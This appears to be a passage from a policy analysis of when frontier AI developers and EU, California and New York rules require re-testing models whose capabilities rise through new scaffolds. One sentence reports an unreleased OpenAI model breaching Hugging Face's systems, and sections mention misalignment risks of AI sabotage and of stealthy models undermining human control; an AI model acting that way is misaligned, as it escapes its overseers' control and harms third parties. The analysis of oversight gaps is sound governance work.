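Under the July 2026 version, each report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of a coverage date. It must include every publicly available model and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either from automated research or from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

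For each of these models, Anthropic describes the evaluations and their results, the safeguards in place and how well they work. It then analyses the risk that remains and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report.

This arrangement removes the difficulty with models A and B, because every report must cover A as long as A is on sale, whatever the company has found out about B. However, Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, and it has to justify the grouping. A reader interested in A would want to know whether the shared analysis is based on tests of A itself.

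Anthropic's current policy does not require new tests of a model already in use. Anthropic has to report evaluations and results for each model, but it does not have to repeat the evaluations, use the latest scaffolds or state when each test took place. In July it could publish January's results for an unchanged model and still meet the written requirements. The 2025 policy required testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, but the main text of the current policy does not mention scaffolding.

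Other parts of the policy, however, give Anthropic some duty to consider gains from better scaffolds. The company has to assess the risk as it stands on the coverage date, and it promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, with capability evaluations as its example. If scaffolds have improved greatly since January, a careful analyst can't assume that January's results still hold. But the policy doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to measure the gain, and without running the model in the new scaffold, an analyst may have little idea whether a success rate of 20% has become 25% or 50%.

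Similarly, each report must describe noteworthy changes in Anthropic's safeguards since the previous report, but it is not required to describe changes in what an existing model can do with newer tools.

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the separate coverage date, which can fall up to 30 days before publication. The company said this would make it easier to write thorough reports without incorporating recent developments at short notice. It had made a similar choice in 2024, when it accepted less frequent testing in the hope of better testing. If a scaffold appears just after the coverage date, Anthropic can leave it out of the report published a month later, and the next report may be another six months away. The total wait is about seven months, the same as under the old rule when testing took a month.

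Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets the new deadline, because they can see when a Risk Report comes out. Under the 2024 rule, comprehensive assessments were internal, and Anthropic planned to publish summaries when it released a model. If it started an assessment of an existing model late, the public would probably learn of it only if Anthropic disclosed it. But to judge whether a reassuring result in a Risk Report is still current, readers would also need the date of the test and a description of the scaffold, and Anthropic has not committed to publishing either.

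## Triggers based on a change to the model or product

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all dropped the multiples of effective compute that triggered new assessments, and Anthropic's remaining deadline applies to a report rather than tests. Under their current frameworks, a new assessment depends mainly on the company judging that a model or product has changed enough to matter. That judgement can include gains from any source, such as a better scaffold, and the company can make it as soon as the scaffold appears. In practice, a lot depends on which comparison each framework requires and who makes it.

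The earlier example, of a model tested and released in January and a better scaffold built in June, can be applied to all three companies. Suppose the scaffold raises the unchanged model's score on a set of AI research tasks from 20% to 50%. The builder might be a customer, a product team at the developer, or the developer's own researchers, who keep it for internal use.

### OpenAI's covered deployments

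Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, uses the term "covered deployments" for the releases and changes that OpenAI must assess. As noted earlier, these are deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. A Safeguards Report describes those safeguards and the evidence that they work. OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

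- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents that only its own staff use
- any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model that leaves its Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable"
- small updates, and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), that turn out to be significantly more capable than OpenAI expected

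Agentic systems and internal agents therefore count, but only if they advance the frontier. New features of an existing model can also count. OpenAI lists "significant new features" as a change in deployment conditions, alongside letting customers fine-tune a model and releasing its weights. A feature counts only if it means the old reports no longer describe the model well.

An agent that fails the frontier condition can still count as a change in deployment conditions. Suppose OpenAI already has a newer model that completes 50% of the research tasks. An agent that brings the January model up to 50% doesn't advance the frontier, but it makes that model's Capabilities Report out of date, because the report relies on a score of 20%. This matters if the January model is still on sale with weaker safeguards than the newer one.

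If a product team at OpenAI ships the June scaffold, the framework should therefore apply, provided that a model scoring 50% has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. If OpenAI's researchers use the scaffold only internally, whether the framework applies depends on whether they have built a "significant" agent that advances the frontier. A customer's scaffold is much harder to include, because fine-tuning access, released weights and new features are all things that OpenAI provides. One could argue that a model's deployment conditions include tools other people have built around it, but that is a strained reading.

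Under the framework, a customer's scaffold could also prompt action in two less direct ways. OpenAI promises to watch for changes in elicitation techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed". Strictly, this commits OpenAI to reconsider the tests, not to rerun them on deployed models, though discovering that a test was too weak would be a good reason to repeat it. OpenAI can also fast-track a decision when a severe risk develops rapidly, for example because its understanding of a model's safety has changed, but this only helps once someone has noticed the problem.

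The general condition about thresholds also means that some large gains do not require a new assessment. Version 2 has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model has reached High in cybersecurity and has a Safeguards Report for that level, a scaffold that makes it better at hacking requires a new assessment only if the model might now reach Critical, or if the existing safeguards no longer deal with the risk. This saves OpenAI from proving the same thing twice. But there is no level above Critical. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". On the framework's wording, a scaffold that made Astra even better at hacking would require a new assessment only if it cast doubt on the safeguards.

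If OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model that was below the High threshold, it presumes that the result will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for a compressed model, which is usually a little weaker than the original. It is less safe for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can make a model better at using tools.

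### Who decides at OpenAI

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, makes the final decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Company leadership can act without the group's participation, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

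OpenAI has less discretion once a model is covered. The model goes through automated tests, and for each one OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The group then reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper investigation. But only covered models go through this process, so it cannot correct an earlier decision that a change was too minor to count.

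The framework does not make anyone responsible for spotting unclear cases. A product team that considers its new feature minor might never ask the group about it. OpenAI therefore relies on having safety staff who know its models and products well enough to notice. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

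### Whether OpenAI has replaced these rules

Version 2 still appears to be in force as of early December 2026, although OpenAI announced in August that it would change the framework. The announcement followed a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way because OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* was more cautious, reporting that the company was "looking to evolve" the framework. When OpenAI rated Astra on 1 September, it used the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update.

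OpenAI has since changed its practice. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally OpenAI releases it to people outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and at each stage it evaluates whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

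This is stricter than the April 2025 examples for internal use, because the review takes place before employees can use the model for practical work, whether or not anyone thinks it advances the frontier. A model that customers already have has no next stage, so a customer's scaffold would not trigger a review. A scaffold from OpenAI's own product team might, if the company treats new tools as a change in the model's access.

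According to the same post, OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. Monitoring could reveal that customers have begun to get far more out of an old model. Someone would then have to decide whether to run a new test, and the post includes no rule for deciding.

### Anthropic's off-cycle analyses

Anthropic publishes some analyses, called "off-cycle updates", between its regular Risk Reports. It last refined the rules for these updates in May 2026, and they appear in the July version of its policy. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations, which the policy words differently in several ways.

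| | Public models | Internal models |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Anthropic deploys the model | Anthropic determines that the model meets the standard |
| Standard | "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed | risks that "significantly exceed" those of every such model |
| Risks concerned | chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, automated research | high-stakes misalignment, automated research |
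| Deadline | at deployment | 30 days after the determination |

High-stakes misalignment here means the risk that an AI system with wide access and some skill at deception could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic probably leaves weapons out of the internal rule because outsiders cannot use an internal model unless they steal it.

If a customer builds the June scaffold, the rule for public models does not apply on any natural reading, because Anthropic has not deployed anything. Anthropic then does not have to cover the gain until the next Risk Report, unless its own staff adopt the scaffold and the internal rule applies.

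If an Anthropic product team launches the scaffold with the January model inside it, whether a new analysis is required depends on what "model" means. On a narrow reading, it means only the weights, and no analysis is required because the model is the same one Anthropic deployed in January, not a significantly more capable one. On a broad reading, it means the model and scaffold together, and Anthropic has released a more capable system. The narrow reading is closer to the text, which refers to deploying a model and does not mention launching a new product around an old one.

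Even on the broad reading, the outcome depends on how Anthropic compares the models. Suppose it publicly analysed a newer model in May, and that model completes 40% of the research tasks with the old scaffold and 70% with the June scaffold. The January model completes 50% with the June scaffold, which beats the May model's published 40% but not the 70% it would get with the same scaffold. Anthropic could defend either comparison. Using the same scaffold is the better way to rank two models, while comparing against the published result better shows whether the public analysis still describes what people can do.

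The internal rule fits a scaffold much better because it applies when Anthropic determines that it *has* an internally deployed model that could pose greater risks, which doesn't require a new deployment. It also compares risk rather than capability, and risk depends on what staff let a model do and which tools they give it. In ordinary English, a model that Anthropic sells is also internally deployed if its staff use it at work. If Anthropic's researchers connect the January model to the June scaffold and let it run experiments by itself, the risk from automated research could rise a lot without any change to the weights.

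The scope of Anthropic's Risk Reports supports this reading. Anthropic defines that scope in nearly the same words about risk, and the minimum condition mentioned earlier, large-scale and fully autonomous research, concerns how Anthropic uses the model. A scaffold could make an unchanged model meet that condition by turning a system that answers researchers' questions into one that does the research.

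The rule can still be read narrowly. Anthropic could point out that it has already published an analysis of the January model, so the model would have to exceed the risks of a group that includes itself. One could reply that the analysis covered the model only with the scaffolding it had in January. I think that reply fits the rule's purpose, but the rule's wording compares one model with other models and doesn't mention a model whose own risks have grown.

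The 30 days also run from the determination, not from the day the scaffold comes into use. Suppose researchers start using the scaffold on 1 June, someone measures the gain in mid-August, and Anthropic determines on 1 September that the risk is significantly greater. The analysis would then be due by 1 October, four months after the risk arose. The policy sets no deadline for measuring the gain or reaching a conclusion about it.

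For public models, the standard rises with each published analysis. An analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, is enough to add that model to the comparison group. If each card covers the relevant risks, Anthropic compares each new model with the one just before it, so a series of modest improvements may never include a "significantly more capable" model. This problem is less serious than under a compute multiple, because each model in the series has had some public analysis. But a brief discussion in a system card raises the standard as much as a thorough one.

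The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and so would presumably choose between the narrow and broad readings. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could check that an analysis came out within 30 days of a determination, but might not ask whether Anthropic should have made the determination in June.

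### Google DeepMind's rules for later versions

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, required a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It also required one for a later version of the model if that version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The requirement ended when Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one, so an older model could remain on sale without further assessment under this rule.

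Version 3.1, from April 2026, removes that end point but adds a second condition. Google now requires a further assessment only if a later version has materially improved and the company believes the improvement could undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. In version 3.0, this concern was Google's reason for testing after a material improvement, but staff must now decide whether it applies before they test.

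There is a good argument for the second condition. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 40% on a set of tasks. An update that takes it from 5% to 10% doubles its score but leaves it far from danger, so a full assessment would probably be a waste of time. An update from 35% to 39% matters much more. However, the version must meet both conditions, so staff could decide that four percentage points is not a material increase and never consider how close the model is to 40%.

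Google judges whether a version has materially improved by comparing it with the last version that had a full assessment, which avoids the problem of small releases described earlier. It does this after a post-training run, using the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and results on general benchmarks. It "may" also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Without these tests, staff would have to infer from general benchmarks how close the model is to a dangerous level.

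The June scaffold involves no post-training run or later version of the model, so nothing in this procedure would prompt a comparison, whoever built the scaffold. Google could still choose to act, since it says that it manages risk before and after deployment and may update its assessments based on what it learns from monitoring models on the market. But it doesn't specify when staff should use these general powers.

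Automated AI research is an exception. One of Google's thresholds applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google expects such acceleration to come from systems of models built into its researchers' workflows, not from a model alone. Google may use its own rate of progress, as well as tests, to judge whether the threshold has been met. If the June scaffold made Google's researchers much faster, the speedup would be visible in their work even if nobody repeated the January test.

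### What Tracked Capability Levels add

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, one of the update's two main changes according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary. These levels sit below the framework's main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, and concern significant rather than severe harm. There are two so far. One covers models that help people with limited resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control.

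A tracked level below the critical level can bring an assessment forward. If a model is below every level, Google accepts the risk on the ground that the model lacks the necessary capabilities. An improvement that might take the model past a tracked level undermines that reasoning, even if the model is still far from the critical level.

Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google must also carry out "periodic residual risk assessments" of the danger that remains after safeguards. These cover high-risk uses inside the company and may consider the model's capabilities. Google will therefore review even an unchanged model again, and a careful reviewer would ask what new scaffolds it has been running in. In version 3.0, Google had described a nearly identical level as illustrative only.

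Google doesn't say how long a period is. The reviews concern misalignment, so they would not necessarily cover a customer who uses a scaffold to plan an attack. There is also no tracked level for cyberattacks, so the new levels would have added nothing if the June scaffold had improved hacking rather than research.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

The commitments that METR quoted in its 2025 survey show that the same problem arises elsewhere.

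| Company | Commitment | Effect on a customer's new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | re-evaluates deployed models before major updates | probably none, because Amazon has not updated the model |
| Microsoft | runs a preliminary assessment, and a full one if the results warrant it | counts only if Microsoft repeats the preliminary assessment with the new scaffold |
| Meta | seeks to account for tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem" when it tests | should count in the next test, but does not itself prompt one |

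Amazon's commitment covers when to test and Meta's covers which tools to use in the test. To assess the June scaffold promptly, a company would need both commitments and a way to learn that the scaffold exists.

### Whether companies should judge for themselves

Flexibility is the main argument for relying on judgement. After its first year with a framework, Anthropic concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies, and explained in its 2024 list of changes that specific methods can become outdated as research moves on. A fixed rule can also waste effort. If a developer makes ten small releases a year and only two change any dangerous ability, requiring a full assessment of each one produces eight assessments of little value.

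The saving depends on identifying the right two releases. If staff use a quick check that detects a real change four times out of five, they will catch both releases in only 64% of years (0.8 × 0.8). The errors are also unlikely to be random, because a quick check with an old scaffold misses gains that depend on a new one.

Judgement also allows a quick response, which is a more important advantage for scaffolding. A person who sees that a new scaffold has raised a model's score from 20% to 50% can order a test that week. But someone has to run the model in the scaffold to discover the gain, and none of the three frameworks requires a developer to do so each time an important new scaffold appears.

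The main objection is that the company decides whether its own rule applies. Deciding that a change is significant leads to more work, possible delay and, at Anthropic, a public analysis, while deciding that it is not has no immediate drawback for the company. None of the three companies promises to publish its decisions that a change is not significant, so outsiders mostly see the cases in which the company decided to act. This can affect the results even if everyone is honest, because words such as "significantly" and "material" are vague enough for a busy team to prefer the convenient answer.

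The companies acknowledge that these judgements are difficult. Google says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had responded by promising a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This change was useful because Anthropic no longer had to settle whether a model had crossed the threshold before it was obliged to publish an analysis, though it still had to judge which models were clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

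Internal checks reduce the problem somewhat. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. But these checks work best when there is a decision to examine. If nobody considered whether the June scaffold mattered, there may be no test result to request and no clear breach to report.

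A shared numerical limit would take some of the decision away from the company. OpenAI's leaders have proposed one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December that draws on TechCrunch. Under the proposal, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI favours basing the limits on a combination of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations.

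Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so, like effective compute, it misses gains from scaffolding. In the earlier example, a fourfold rise in effective compute lowered the loss from 2.00 to about 1.944, which lowers perplexity from 7.39 to about 6.99. The June scaffold would leave perplexity at 7.39. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Companies would have to rely on the other evaluations to catch scaffolding gains, and would need to run them with up-to-date scaffolds.

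Judgement is therefore hard to replace, but it works better when it can bring a test forward but not delay it. Anthropic's 2024 policy came close to this, since the Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment early and the six-month condition applied regardless. Without such a deadline, a decision that nothing significant has changed can stand indefinitely. A developer could make these decisions easier to check by giving the outside reviewers a record of each one, including the scaffold its staff used and the score they obtained.

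## Re-assessment duties in law and the EU Code of Practice

Companies can rewrite their own frameworks when a rule becomes inconvenient or out of date, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done, but they can't change the law. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European rules are the most detailed on reassessment and explicitly mention tools and run-time computation.

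### The continuing duty in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name, must evaluate such a model and assess and reduce its risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that this work must continue throughout the model's life, and may include more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

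The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the main pretraining run and includes any later development by the provider. In the EU, a model from January that runs in a scaffold from June can therefore be the same model and still need a new assessment. This avoids the ambiguity in Anthropic's rule for public models.

The Act doesn't set a schedule for re-assessment, but providers can follow the one in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show that it meets its legal duties by other adequate means. The part on severe risks is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models advanced enough to fall under these duties.

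### Light evaluations and full assessments

Companies that sign the Code carry out light evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points and must justify them in its framework. The Code suggests defining them by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computation a model uses at run time. Affordances are what a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do, and the Code's examples include access to tools and to other AI models.

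METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's list could look like. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code, and added California's law as a source when it revised its August draft in November. In the November draft, the developer runs light evaluations at these points:

- at every twofold rise in effective compute
- after each stage of post-training
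- before giving new teams access to the model
- before giving the model new tools or other abilities
- before using the model to run significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

The fourth trigger would require a developer to test a model before connecting it to a new set of tools, whether or not anyone expected a large gain. METR does not present the draft as a recommendation and does not believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

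Light evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards for full testing, including the one for elicitation, so they can miss gains from a new scaffold, as can the preliminary assessments at Microsoft and G42.

In a full assessment, the company identifies the model's risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete a full assessment before it first puts a model on the market, and later in two situations:

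1. It has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has become materially weaker.
2. Six months have passed since its last report on a model that is among its most capable on the market, and no exception applies.

In both situations, the company must also update its Model Report, which explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. It must base the update on the full assessment, which ties reports to assessments more firmly than Anthropic's policy does. But the company doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", so the amount of new testing depends on how much the company thinks has changed.

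### The wording that covers scaffolds

The Code gives five examples of reasonable grounds for an update. Three of them could apply to a new scaffold:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for example through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute".
- The way people use the model, or integrate it into AI systems, has changed materially.
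- New developments materially undermine the validity of earlier evaluations outside the test environment, or materially improve evaluation methods.

In the example, the June scaffold raises an unchanged model's score from 20% to 50%. The model has gained tools if the developer's product team ships the scaffold, and its integrations have changed if a customer builds it. Either way, the January evaluation no longer describes what people can do with the model. The list doesn't use the word "scaffold", but the Code's standards for full testing mention scaffolding.

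A fourth example lets a company define its own trigger for an update. Each Model Report must describe foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold, and the company has grounds for an update if one of them occurs. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 40% on a set of hacking tasks. The company could choose as its condition the release of any public scaffold with which the model scores above 30%, though the Code would also allow a much vaguer condition.

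The deadline for updating the report depends on who changed the model. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment and update the report before offering the changed version on the market. If a customer made the change, the company should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it, which the Code doesn't define in days. The AI Office must then receive the update within five business days of the company approving it internally. A company acting in good faith can delay this by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report.

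The stricter deadline for its own products could discourage the company from recognising a material change. Under the Code, an appropriate period for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. A product team might therefore have to postpone a launch by a month if it calls its new scaffold a material change, but could launch immediately if it calls the change minor.

The greater difficulty with customers' scaffolds is finding out about them. The Code requires companies to gather information about a model's capabilities and affordances after release. It suggests watching software repositories and public forums, supporting public leaderboards and collecting feedback from users. Unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, the company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest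 safeguards. These measures make it more likely that someone will notice a large gain, but they don't oblige anyone to test for dangerous capabilities each time a popular scaffold appears.

The Code is weaker for a model that stays inside the company, because it ties the fixed points for a full assessment to putting a model on the market. An unreleased model in a new research scaffold would get only light evaluations, unless their results warranted a fuller assessment. However, the Commission treats some internal use as putting a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service for other people. It is unclear whether using a model to help develop its successor would qualify.

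### Exceptions to the six-month rule

A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report. This exception is narrow because under the Code any change rules it out, whether or not the change is material. Giving the model a new tool changes its affordances, even if nobody has measured a gain in capability.

The six-month update rule may not apply to older models. It covers only a company's most capable models, and the company can skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month. If a company releases one model in January and a much stronger one by May, it may not have to provide the six-month update on the January model in July, even if customers are still building new scaffolds around that model. From then on, only a material change would require an update. Anthropic's Risk Reports are broader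 because they cover every model the company currently sells.

The third exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified. The company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. There must be no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies is also exempt from independent external evaluation.

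A new scaffold can change this comparison. Suppose reference model A scores 30% on a set of hacking tasks with the best scaffold available in January, and model B scores 28%. B therefore counts as similarly safe. In June, a new scaffold raises A's score to 40% and B's to 55%. B gains more because it is better at using tools. The January benchmarks did not indicate that this would happen, and B loses its exemption only once the company knows about the difference or has reasonable grounds to suspect it.

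A model that was on the market before the Code was published can also serve as the reference model, even if it never had a full assessment under the Code. The company must know enough about that model's characteristics and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a new scaffold gives the company reasonable grounds to think so, it has six months to find another reference model for B or complete the work it had skipped. Direct evidence that B itself had become more dangerous would call for an update sooner.

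### Whether a scaffold can make someone a provider

These duties usually stay with the original provider. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties for the modified version only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

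If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the limit is 2 × 10^25. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must use a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is one-sixth of the limit in this example. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the limit and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

A scaffold on its own uses no training compute, so it counts as zero under this test however much it improves the model. Because the compute test is only indicative, one could argue that a rise from 20% to 50% is a significant change in capabilities. But the Commission deals separately with companies that build a system around another company's model. Such a company may become the provider of the *system*, with separate duties under the Act, while the original developer remains the provider of the model. A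 scaffold alone seems unlikely to change who provides the model.

Fine-tuning a model to work better in a scaffold does count as a modification, but it rarely reaches the threshold of one third of the original training compute. A company that added the reinforcement learning stage from the earlier example to another developer's model would use only 10%.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the one-third test sound more like a fixed rule, because it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. Neither document is definitive, since the guidelines are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

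It makes sense to leave the duty with the original developer because it has the weights, the version without safeguards and the earlier test results. The Commission justified the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the Commission expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which seem to include ordinary scaffolds.

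### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

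The statute requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, but it doesn't define "substantially modified". According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must also implement and comply with its framework, so each one is legally bound by the definition it writes. A company that counts new tools as a modification therefore has a broader reporting duty than one that counts only changes to the weights.

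A customer's scaffold is unlikely to trigger this duty, because the developer has not deployed anything new. If the developer's own product team ships the scaffold, whether the duty applies depends on the company's definition. Even if it applies, the immediate requirement is to publish a report. Whether the company must run new tests first depends mainly on what it promised in its framework.

New York's RAISE Act had no such reporting requirement until the legislature amended it in 2026. The new requirement mirrors California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications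 on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A customer who builds a scaffold around a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have no reporting duty under the act.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That is little money for the largest developers, so they might care more about the publicity than the fine.

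### How OpenAI wrote the duties down

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. The summary is narrower than the Code in several places.

| | EU Code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model that may require an update | post-training, additional tools, more inference compute | further post-training |
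| Changes in use or integration | any material change in use or in integration into AI systems | use or integrations "into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk |
| Every six months | update the report, unless an exception applies | decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for unchanged models | no change in capabilities, tendencies or affordances | no material change in capabilities |
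| Light evaluations | required at appropriate trigger points | OpenAI "may" run them "from time to time" |

These differences matter when a developer gives a model new tools. Suppose OpenAI gives one of its most capable models a terminal and memory in April, without measuring the effect on dangerous tasks. By July, the model's affordances have changed, so the Code's exception for unchanged models doesn't apply. But under OpenAI's wording, staff could conclude that they know of no material change in capabilities and leave the report as it is.

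OpenAI's listed grounds for updating a report are only examples, though, and the fuller framework may follow the Code more closely. The public document also repeats the Preparedness Framework's warning that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, but it doesn't make a better scaffold a trigger for new testing.

The summary is also of limited help in California. OpenAI's rules on updating reports apply only to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and the document doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified" or give a test for it. The closest it comes is two possible triggers for light evaluations: the release of an updated model, and reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The Preparedness Framework's rules on covered deployments are closer to a definition because they include significant new features, but OpenAI did not write them as a test for California's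 reports.

### What an outside authority can do

A company has the final say on what its voluntary framework means, but under the AI Act the European Commission can reject the company's interpretation. In the first year, the AI Office worked with companies that had signed the Code and treated incomplete compliance as good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including through fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

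Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, which makes these models the last to come under the rules. They also have the oldest test results, and outside developers have had the most time to build better scaffolds for them.

The Code also requires companies to give the AI Office a Model Report containing all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks, a description of how testers elicited its capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could use these to tell whether a reassuring score came from an outdated scaffold. The public gets at most a summary, and only where the company needs to publish one to assess or reduce the risk.

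Companies must also record their key decisions about risk and give these records to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could then learn that a company had judged a new scaffold too minor to matter.

The company still judges first whether a change is material, but the "reasonable grounds" standard does not depend only on what its staff say they believed. If staff had seen a scaffold raise a model's score on hacking tasks from 20% to 50%, the company would struggle to defend leaving its report unchanged. If they had never tried the scaffold, the Commission would have to argue that adequate monitoring would have revealed the gain.

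## How much better scaffolding adds to a model already tested

A company that never tries a new scaffold on an old model may miss large capability gains or only small ones. Researchers have found both with the weights unchanged, and the size of the gain seems to depend mainly on what the first scaffold lacked.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a maths exam and ten points on a hacking test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain mentioned earlier, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a paper that Anthropic cites in its policy.

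A scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a test score as much as the scaffold does. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test, and 45% with a new scaffold. If a model of the same family would need five times the training compute to score 45% without the scaffold, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain on this test is 5.

The researchers searched published results for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. They took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's as the minimum gain from the enhancement.

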